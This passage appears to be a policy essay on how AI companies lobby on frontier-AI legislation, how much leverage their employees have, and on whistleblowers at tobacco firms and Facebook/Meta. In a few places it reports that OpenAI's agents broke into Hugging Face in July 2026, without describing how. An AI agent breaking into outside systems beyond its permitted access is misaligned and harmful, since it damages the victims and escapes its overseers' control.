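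Under the leaked text, states would lose the power to require safety disclosures, outside evaluations and incident reports from AI developers, but they would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. Another clause lists state action to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that the text doesn't connect this clause to the part that pre-empts state law, so as written the states would keep that power. But somebody probably meant to take it away, since the clause has no other obvious purpose.

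Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The table also includes the proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November.

| | Who evaluates models | Who can stop one | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed | An agency, directly or through a court | Narrow pre-emption, only in return for a strong federal law |
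| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed evaluators | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft, September | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | One federal court, at Commerce's request | Pre-emption on the same subjects, and apparently on halting models |
| Amodei's proposal, 30 November | Government agencies or licensed evaluators | The government, if abilities outrun safeguards | States may pass stricter laws |

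### The critics and the company's reply

The strongest criticisms concerned the court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He thought the bill would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it already was. Wiblin doubted that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent.

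People also worried about the evaluators. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and no agency would license them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. The June framework had warned of this "evaluator shopping" and suggested assigning evaluators at random in some cases.

Bullock was otherwise fairly positive, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had proposed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In fuller comments included in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he credited the draft with giving auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would. But he thought political support for safety had grown since July and that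 a new bill should have gone further.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered on 18 October in a post that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft left out some things the company would ultimately like in law. He said the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. He argued that a court should apply a meaningful standard because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He added that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law that didn't limit regulation somewhere.

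Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. This justifies involving a court, but it doesn't justify the clause on the states. A company that distrusts the federal government should want someone else to be able to act when federal officials won't. Wiblin, who accepts the reason for distrust, suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. A judge would still protect against a vindictive official, and the states could act if a federal official was negligent.

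Cimino's point about California's thresholds is also weaker than it looks. thezvi observes that the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face would have fallen below those thresholds. California's law doesn't use its definition of catastrophe as the test for a federal court order, so a threshold that works tolerably there may be far too high in a law that does.

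### Who changed Anthropic's position

Cimino promised to revise the wording on pre-emption, reconsider the thresholds and work on evaluator shopping. In response to events, he had already included a provision in the draft that let a court halt a model a developer was using only internally, which thezvi called a big improvement. At first he offered the states fairly little, mainly a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut its models down.

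By the end of November the company's position had moved much further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei now wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. He also asked that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones.

Employees may have helped to bring this about. thezvi publicised the leak partly so that they could ask questions, and Wiblin urged them to tell the company it was a bad proposal. But Amodei may instead have given up something that Anthropic was about to lose anyway. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's proposal, Trahan announced that her bill would let stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech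 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Only internal messages from October could distinguish between these explanations.

The episode is discouraging for anyone who had fought for the June framework. Suppose a policy employee had persuaded Anthropic to write in it that Congress shouldn't pre-empt state law without a strong federal regime. She would have shaped the public position, but the text that reached Congress three months later didn't meet her condition, and she might not have seen it. Wiblin complains that circulating the draft privately made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. Anthropic promised to revise the draft only after it leaked, and the promise came two days later. If Anthropic published its legislative drafts when it sent them to Congress, its employees could compare them with its stated principles while lawmakers were still reading.

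### OpenAI's positions and its staff

OpenAI has also called for regulation while resisting some specific rules. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that companies developing large language models should need a licence. Anna Makanju, who led the company's policy work, sat behind him. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Altman has since backed away from the idea. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which TIME published the following year, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The European Union's AI Act eventually included separate rules for general-purpose models, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the code of practice that goes with them.

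In August 2024 Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, replaced Makanju. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, at the time, and says it took that position before Lehane got the job. Some long-serving employees considered the bill fairly light. A group of them signed an open letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve it, and Jason Kwon, the chief of strategy, told staff they were free to sign. Newsom vetoed the bill.

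OpenAI deserves some credit for letting employees contradict it in public, but this freedom is much more useful to a researcher than to a lobbyist. A researcher can sign a letter urging the governor to approve a bill and go back to her experiments, while a lobbyist who signed it would have to ask the same governor's office to veto the bill.

Executives can also undercut positions their own staff present. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these depend on methods that don't exist yet. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasts the company's state-by-state strategy, which its top strategist calls "reverse federalism", with the money its president has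 given to a group that wants to pre-empt state laws.

That president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the group, Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the donation as personal. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which opposes federal pre-emption. Anthropic's draft bill offered Congress a form of the pre-emption that its donation was meant to prevent. Lobbyists at either company could sincerely present its official position and still mislead a legislator about what its leaders would fight for.

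In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a policy executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. According to KFGO's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The company also said her departure was unrelated to issues she had raised.

The order of events doesn't show who is right, because someone whose job involves objecting will usually have objected to something shortly before she is dismissed. It would help to know whether the complaint came before her objections and how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar complaints. Her former colleagues probably don't know either, and some may now object less even if OpenAI's account is true.

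### Support for binding rules and the charge of capture

Companies' policy staff sometimes support binding rules. In August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, after asking for amendments and getting many of them. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, a California bill on safety frameworks that later became law.

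Critics of companies' support for regulation call it regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally originates this way. Philip Morris, for example, backed the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Rivals nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising and new products would protect the leading brand. But health groups had wanted the agency to have that power for years. A company can support a good law for selfish reasons, so its motive doesn't settle whether the law is good.

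David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture. He said the draft bill's lower threshold could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The June framework mostly avoids this problem because it covers only developers who train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Sacks has a better case against the draft, whose broader category uses only the computing test, set at a tenth of California's level. How much this would hurt a startup depends on which duties apply to that category.

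The safety advocates' complaint is almost the opposite of his. They think Anthropic wanted a law that was weak enough for it to accept and that would displace stronger ones. There is more evidence for their view. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances. Yet Hashim points out that the draft would not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft also pre-empted state laws, only Congress could have tightened the rules.

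Still, a company that only wanted to avoid regulation had easier options than supporting SB 53, such as joining the firms that lobbied against state laws. Negotiators also usually offer less than they would accept. The better test of a company's sincerity is whether it keeps supporting a bill after legislators make it stricter. The same test applies to OpenAI's calls for federal rules. If the new Congress takes up Trahan's revised bill with the emergency orders still in it, Anthropic's federal affairs team will have to say whether the company supports that power, which its own draft left out.

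## The bargaining power of employees

The engineers who train Anthropic's models have more bargaining power than its federal affairs team, meaning that the company would suffer more if the engineers left, slowed down or discouraged recruits. If the federal affairs team resigned together over a bill, the company would get some bad press and then hire another team, whereas it might have no new model for months if the engineers resigned together. Bargaining power gives a company reason to take seriously the threat of exit that Hirschman describes.

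Suppose 20 engineers at an AI developer say they will leave unless it postpones a release. Managers think there is a 25 percent chance that the engineers mean it, and that losing them would delay the next model by eight weeks. If each week of delay costs $50 million, refusing has an expected cost of $100 million. The managers should accept a postponement that costs less than that, such as one week ($50 million), and refuse one that costs more, such as four weeks ($200 million).

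Employees have the most bargaining power when they have scarce skills, act together and have good offers elsewhere, and when managers can't wait. Tobacco and oil scientists met few of these conditions. Hardly anyone else could have done Victor DeNoble's experiments, but Philip Morris closed his laboratory without selling fewer cigarettes. Exxon could also pump oil without climate research. There were too few of these scientists to organise a disruptive strike. Software engineers had more leverage because the product depended on their daily work, rivals wanted to hire them, and thousands of them could reach one another on internal mailing lists.

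### Project Maven and later protests

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. The following spring about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

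This was a success for the employees, but it cost Google little. The company told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, an amount equal to about 35 minutes of its parent company's revenue that year. Some sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been less than 0.2 percent of revenue. Losing a few dozen senior engineers could easily have cost more than the original contract. The concession was also temporary, since Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

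Other companies were willing to work on Project Maven, including Clarifai, a small AI company where Liz O'Sullivan worked. In January 2019 she wrote to its chief executive on behalf of a group of employees, asking whether their technology would go into weapons and proposing ethical commitments. *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019) reports that he later told a meeting that Clarifai would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons, and that she quit the next day. She concluded that executives had more power than workers and that legislation was the best way to change things.

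Companies often responded to protests with something easier than what the staff wanted. Maldonado reports that when Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, its chief executive replied that the contract covered email, calendars and documents, not the separation of families. Salesforce employees protested against their company's ties to border and immigration agencies, and Salesforce said its conversations with staff had led it to create an office for the ethical use of technology.

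Amazon conceded more to its staff after over 8,000 of them signed a letter asking for a climate plan. In September 2019, the day before a planned walkout, Jeff Bezos promised that the company would reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. But in April 2020 Amazon dismissed two of the organisers, who had also criticised conditions in its warehouses. It said they had broken company policies, and it settled with them in 2021.

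Google responded much more harshly in 2024 than it had in 2018. That April, employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government that Google shared with Amazon. Google dismissed about 50 people, saying they had disrupted work, and kept the contract. The contract was much larger than Maven, and the sit-ins involved dozens of people instead of thousands. Google had also cut 12,000 jobs the year before, which would have weakened any threat to resign. It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most.

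### The OpenAI letter of 2023

The most powerful staff action at an AI developer was a demand to reinstate its chief executive, not a demand about safety. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the next week, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

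OpenAI's staff met every condition for a strong threat. Nobody else could easily have taken over their work, nearly all of them signed, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. The board couldn't wait, because the staff might have left within days. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal for OpenAI reported in 2024 that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. But OpenAI had given the board power over its chief executive so that the company's mission could come before profit, and staff who threatened to resign forced the board to reverse its decision in less than a week. Staff might do the same to a future board that dismissed a chief executive over a dangerous model. Reformers can't assume that more power for employees means more safety,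 particularly when delaying a model would lower the value of the employees' shares.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In early 2026 staff at rival developers began to organise together. The Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist the same pressure. Organising at more than one company made sense because one company's refusal has little effect if a competitor takes the contract. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included limits on both uses.

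A larger group formed in July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that companies may soon automate AI research and that competition discourages each from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

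*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a slightly earlier copy of the list with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees in its share offering that autumn, so roughly a tenth of its staff had signed.

But the signatories weren't bargaining with their employers. They didn't ask any company to slow down or threaten to do anything if it refused. Some company leaders signed too, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories did not want a pause, only the option of one later.

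The list may still help staff to organise. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his name that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An engineer who privately worries about automated research can now find hundreds of people at their own and rival companies who worry about it too. But 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have disliked publicity, but others may have been nervous about putting their names even to a statement that their bosses supported.

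The companies' later actions are weak evidence of pressure from staff. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the industry might have to pace development, but also that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

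Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower gains in AI's abilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. They are more substantial than anything requested in the statement, but he had signed it himself, so we can't tell whether his employees pushed him. A company slowing down against its chief executive's stated wishes would be better evidence of employees' power.

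### Divisions in November 2026

By November, some employees were making more serious complaints. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and employees who understood what a release would mean feared that executives would choose profit.

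Some staff thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most capable models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the delayed training run. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

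Two dozen sources can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees, and the most worried people may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. Even if most staff share the fears, they can't easily make a joint threat if they want different things. Someone who wants all training to stop and someone who wants better monitoring might still agree on a smaller demand, such as an outside evaluation before the company uses a new model internally. The OpenAI staff of 2023 had an easier task because they all wanted Sam Altman back.

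### Recruits as messengers

Amodei claims that employees can also influence companies they never join. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, notes that Amodei also described the method in 2024, saying that after about five messages the other company "gets really sick of it".

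The mechanism is plausible because a rejected employer learns why it lost someone, which Hirschman thought exit alone doesn't reveal. thezvi worries that the messages could mislead. A candidate may praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, and the rival would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei also has an interest in the claim, since it supports his argument that Anthropic improves the industry by competing in it.

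The spread of safety frameworks fits his account. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. But governments were asking for such frameworks at summits in Britain and South Korea during the same months. Internal messages showing that a rival changed a practice because recruits had complained would be stronger evidence, but no company has published any.

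Anthropic's hiring is a partial test. If recruits cared a lot about its promise to pause, the company should have found hiring harder after it dropped that promise in February 2026. It grew from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300 by the time of its share offering, so it evidently still found plenty of people. It might have grown faster, or attracted more cautious people, if it had kept the promise. Only Anthropic can check, by comparing how many candidates accepted its offers, and why, before and after the change.

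80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, also claims that AI companies fear losing staff and that this gives concerned employees some influence. There is good independent evidence of this fear. When Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers in 2025 with very large pay offers, OpenAI's research chief told staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home, and said the company was adjusting pay. But a company can match a rival's offer without making its product any safer. Higher pay can also weaken a later protest if employees would lose valuable shares by leaving early. The fear of losing staff therefore gives employees influence over safety only if enough of them would turn down the money.

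### Policy staff and automation

Policy staff probably have much less bargaining power than researchers. Few of the first several hundred signatories in akrolsmir's copy list a policy job, although many give no title. More people can write a governance paper than can fix a failing training run, and a policy team's departure seldom delays a model. The main exceptions are people whose reputations reassure outsiders, because the company would lose some protection from criticism if they left. Others are briefly hard to replace, for example in the weeks before a hearing or a legal deadline.

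Policy employees can partly make up for their weaker bargaining power by working with researchers. A policy employee may be the first to notice that a draft loosens a safety commitment, while a researcher who joined because of that commitment may be in a better position to object. For this to work, the researcher has to hear about the draft before managers approve it. A company that lets only a small group see its policy drafts prevents policy employees from combining their knowledge with researchers' leverage.

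Researchers may not keep their bargaining power for long. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already write most of the code at major AI companies. Suppose people do all the research at a company and 30 percent of them leave. If the rest can't cover for them, the company loses 30 percent of its research output. If AI systems later do 80 percent of the work, the same walkout reduces output by only 6 percent.

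That calculation assumes the AI systems can carry on without the people who left. If every result still needs a person's approval, the walkout could again hold up 30 percent of the work. A smaller team would also find it easier to organise, so for a while automation could make the remaining researchers more powerful. But a company could prevent this by automating the approvals too, which would remove a safety check as well as a source of dissent.

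Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new models in AI research would slow this loss of leverage slightly by keeping human researchers necessary for longer. Staff could also use their leverage to win rules that don't depend on it, such as an outside body's right to block a release. They have a better chance of getting such rules before AI systems can do their jobs.

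## Insiders who took evidence outside

An employee may be able to trouble her company by disclosing what she knows, even if her resignation wouldn't. Disclosure doesn't require scarce skills or colleagues who will quit with her. A paralegal, for example, made one of the most damaging disclosures in the history of tobacco.

### Wigand, Williams and the tobacco settlement

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson in 1989, expecting to work on a safer cigarette. He later testified that the company dropped the project and that a lawyer removed discussion of safer products from the minutes of a scientific meeting. He objected to keeping coumarin, a flavouring that had caused tumours in laboratory animals, in pipe tobacco. The company fired him in March 1993, and he signed a confidentiality agreement to keep his severance pay and health insurance.

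In August 1995 Jeffrey Wigand recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS held it back because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing him to break his confidentiality agreement. That November he gave a deposition (sworn evidence taken before a trial) in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry. He said that nicotine was addictive and that his former chief executive had lied to Congress about it. The Wall Street Journal published the deposition in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview nine days later.

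Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for theft, fraud and breach of contract, and its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier to portray him as a liar. He went from earning about $300,000 a year to teaching high school for roughly a tenth of that, and his marriage ended. The company dropped its lawsuit in 1997 as part of settlement talks with the states.

In 1988 Brown & Williamson's law firm in Louisville hired Merrell Williams to sort the company's internal papers. He never tried to reform the company, but he smuggled out about 4,000 pages. He later sought money from the company for heart trouble that he blamed on smoking and on the job, and the law firm got a court order forbidding him to discuss the papers. In 1994 he gave copies to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer working for Mississippi, who passed them to Congress. That May someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" also sent a set to Stanton Glantz,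 a professor at the University of California. In one of the papers, written in 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was in "the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

Brown & Williamson argued that the papers were stolen and legally privileged, but California's courts let the university publish them in 1995. Scruggs had given Williams a job and helped him buy a house, which made Williams's motives easy to attack but didn't change what the general counsel had written in 1963.

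Four states settled separately with the industry for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 settled with the largest manufacturers for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also accepted limits on advertising, closed the Tobacco Institute and agreed to put their litigation documents online. They raised cigarette prices to cover the payments, so smokers paid for much of the settlement, though higher prices also lead some people to smoke less.

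### Sophie Zhang's farewell memo

Sophie Zhang joined Facebook in 2018 as a data scientist on a team that dealt with fake likes, shares and comments, and found that some governments were using them. In August 2018 she reported that people working for Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Honduras, ran hundreds of fake pages that made him look popular. Facebook took nearly a year to remove the network, which began to return within two weeks. A network that harassed the opposition in Azerbaijan stayed up for over a year after she reported it.

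Facebook dismissed Sophie Zhang in September 2020, citing her performance. She turned down $64,000 in severance because accepting it would have barred her from criticising the company. On her last day she posted a memo of about 6,600 words for her colleagues, and BuzzFeed News soon published parts of it. The following year she gave documents to the Guardian under her own name and testified to a committee of the British parliament. Facebook said that it fundamentally disagreed with her account of its priorities and that it had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated manipulation.

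No court or regulator penalised Facebook over what Zhang found. The people most harmed were voters and opposition politicians in countries whose own governments were behind the manipulation, so the officials who might have brought a case had strong reasons not to. Her work had its clearest effects while she was still employed, when Facebook eventually removed fake networks because she kept asking it to.

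### Frances Haugen's documents

Haugen had argued inside Facebook for stronger safeguards and lost. In Democracy Now!'s *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen*, she says she came forward because her work on ethnic violence and foreign interference showed her how little the company cared about them, particularly in Africa and Southeast Asia. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network. She gave them to US regulators and The Wall Street Journal, which began its "Facebook Files" series that September.

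Frances Haugen's lawyers sent at least eight complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors. They argued that Facebook had misled shareholders by making public claims about safety that its own research contradicted. No American agency regulated the safety of social media, so the SEC was one of the few that could plausibly act. The SEC doesn't normally confirm or deny its investigations, so outsiders can't easily tell what became of the complaints.

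Frances Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021. Mark Zuckerberg answered that it was "just not true" that the company put profit over safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*. Facebook also complained that reporters had picked out the worst results. On 11 of the 12 problems covered by the research on teenage girls, those who struggled with the problem more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The exception was body image. Some of the findings came from only 40 teenagers. These were reasonable objections to some headlines, but outsiders could assess them only because Haugen had taken the research.

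She suffered less for it than Wigand. Facebook didn't sue her, and she had savings to live on.

### Arturo Béjar and the Instagram survey

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, after his teenage daughter and her friends received unwanted sexual advances on the app. He told senators in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that almost everything his old group had built was gone, including tools for bullied teenagers.

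The company mainly tracked "prevalence", the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Béjar thought this missed most of the harm. In November 2020 he and his colleagues proposed that Instagram ask users about their bad experiences and set formal goals for reducing them. Managers didn't adopt the whole proposal but gave the team more resources for a survey, as Béjar explains in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), his guide to the papers he released.

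The survey, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021. It asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of harm, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by CCDH, a campaign group that obtained a copy of the survey. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* gives the number of responses as 270,000. Only users who reported a bad experience in the previous seven days went on to give their age and further details.

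This design led Béjar to overstate a figure when he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives on the evening of Haugen's testimony. He wrote that 24.4 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week, but that was the share among those who had reported some bad experience. Since 54.1 percent of that age group had reported one, the share of the whole group was 0.244 × 0.541, or about 13 percent, which matches the figure the researchers later gave him. The same correction lowers the share who felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts from 39.4 percent to about 21 percent.

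His email also described how little the reporting system caught. About half of all users had had a bad experience that week. Of those, 1 percent reported it, and Instagram removed the content in 2 percent of the reported cases, or two for every 10,000 people who had a bad experience.

Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, replied to Béjar with sympathy for his daughter. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, met him and, by Béjar's account, acknowledged the problem. Zuckerberg didn't reply. CCDH also alleges that Béjar could not share the results with other employees and had to write about them as if they were hypothetical.

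Meta disputed much of this in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by afridaynews. Its spokesman pointed out that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. He also called it absurd to suggest that prevalence metrics and user surveys were in conflict, and said the company acted on both.

Béjar's own documents partly support Meta, because they show how hard it is to write rules against what upsets people. Slides from Facebook's earlier research include a post that a 16-year-old boy had reported as bullying: "I got contacts. No more glasses." But Béjar argued that if rules can't identify the harm, the company has to ask the person who experienced it.

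Béjar's contract ended in 2021, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023. He said his written statement marked his retirement from the technology industry and promised that any later work for regulators would be unpaid. He told the Associated Press that executives knew what teenagers were going through and chose not to do things that were "very doable" (Fortune, 2023). A week later senators demanded documents from Meta.

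In August 2026 he was the first witness in the states' trial against Meta. NPR reported that he called some of Meta's optional safety settings "designed to fail", because most teenagers would never turn them on. Under cross-examination he agreed that his former colleagues were capable people and that nobody there, including him, had solved any of the problems he worked on. Meta's lawyer wanted the jury to conclude that the problems were hard. They probably are, but their difficulty doesn't justify telling the public that they are rare.

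### The Meta whistleblowers of 2025

In September 2025 a group of current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about children's safety in virtual reality. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that company lawyers restricted research on the subject and had evidence of harm deleted. Meta called the accusations nonsense and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety.

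The same month, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta, alleging that it had punished him for warning that too many engineers could access users' data. Meta said he had performed poorly and was distorting his former team's work.

If Sattizahn and Savage are right, disclosure may leave later reformers with less evidence to use inside the company or take outside it. A company whose research has made the news may do less of it, or have lawyers supervise the work, as Philip Morris did with DeNoble's.

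### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, Geo News (2026) reported. The trial was the first over the claim that social media companies had designed addictive products. The sum was trivial for either company, but thousands of similar cases were pending.

On 26 August, eight days into the states' trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. A separate deal with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion. That is about 33 days of revenue for Meta, which took in $201 billion in 2025, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. About 30 percent of the total depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying a matching sum. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved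 the multistate deal, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

The changes to the product matter more than the money. Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. An independent auditor can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta must also give teenagers a better way to report harmful content and answer 90 percent of their reports within six hours, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

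The reporting tool resembles one that Béjar asked for in 2023. He also wanted companies to regularly publish how many teenagers receive unwanted advances, but the announced terms don't include that. In Boston 25 News' *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, he praises the section on checking ages because it has measurements, goals and independent tests. His main complaint is that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm", which he had also objected to as a consultant.

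New Mexico didn't join the settlement and won two cases of its own. In the one about children, a Santa Fe jury found in March that Meta had misled users about young people's safety and imposed $375 million in penalties. A judge later added $567 million for teenagers' mental health and ordered new protections (*Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026)).

The other case was mainly about privacy and arose after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles without their owners' consent. In September a jury found that Facebook had deceived users about protecting their data, but that the state hadn't proved Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, according to ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026). On 21 October the judge ordered Meta to pay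 $25 billion, a penalty that was not for harming teenagers and is not yet final. Meta said it would appeal and called the case an attempt to impose a "tax on speech", according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*.

### What lawyers would have found anyway

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It produces far more documents than any insider can take. Williams took about 4,000 pages, while Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco industry yielded roughly 35 million.

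The insiders helped by showing lawyers what to look for. A lawyer who has read one memo about nicotine knows which department to ask about and which names to search for, and can tell when the company's answer is incomplete. Wigand could also explain what documents meant and say who had attended meetings. But Mississippi's lawyers had been planning their case since 1993, before they had the papers or his testimony, so the two men probably strengthened a lawsuit that would have been filed anyway.

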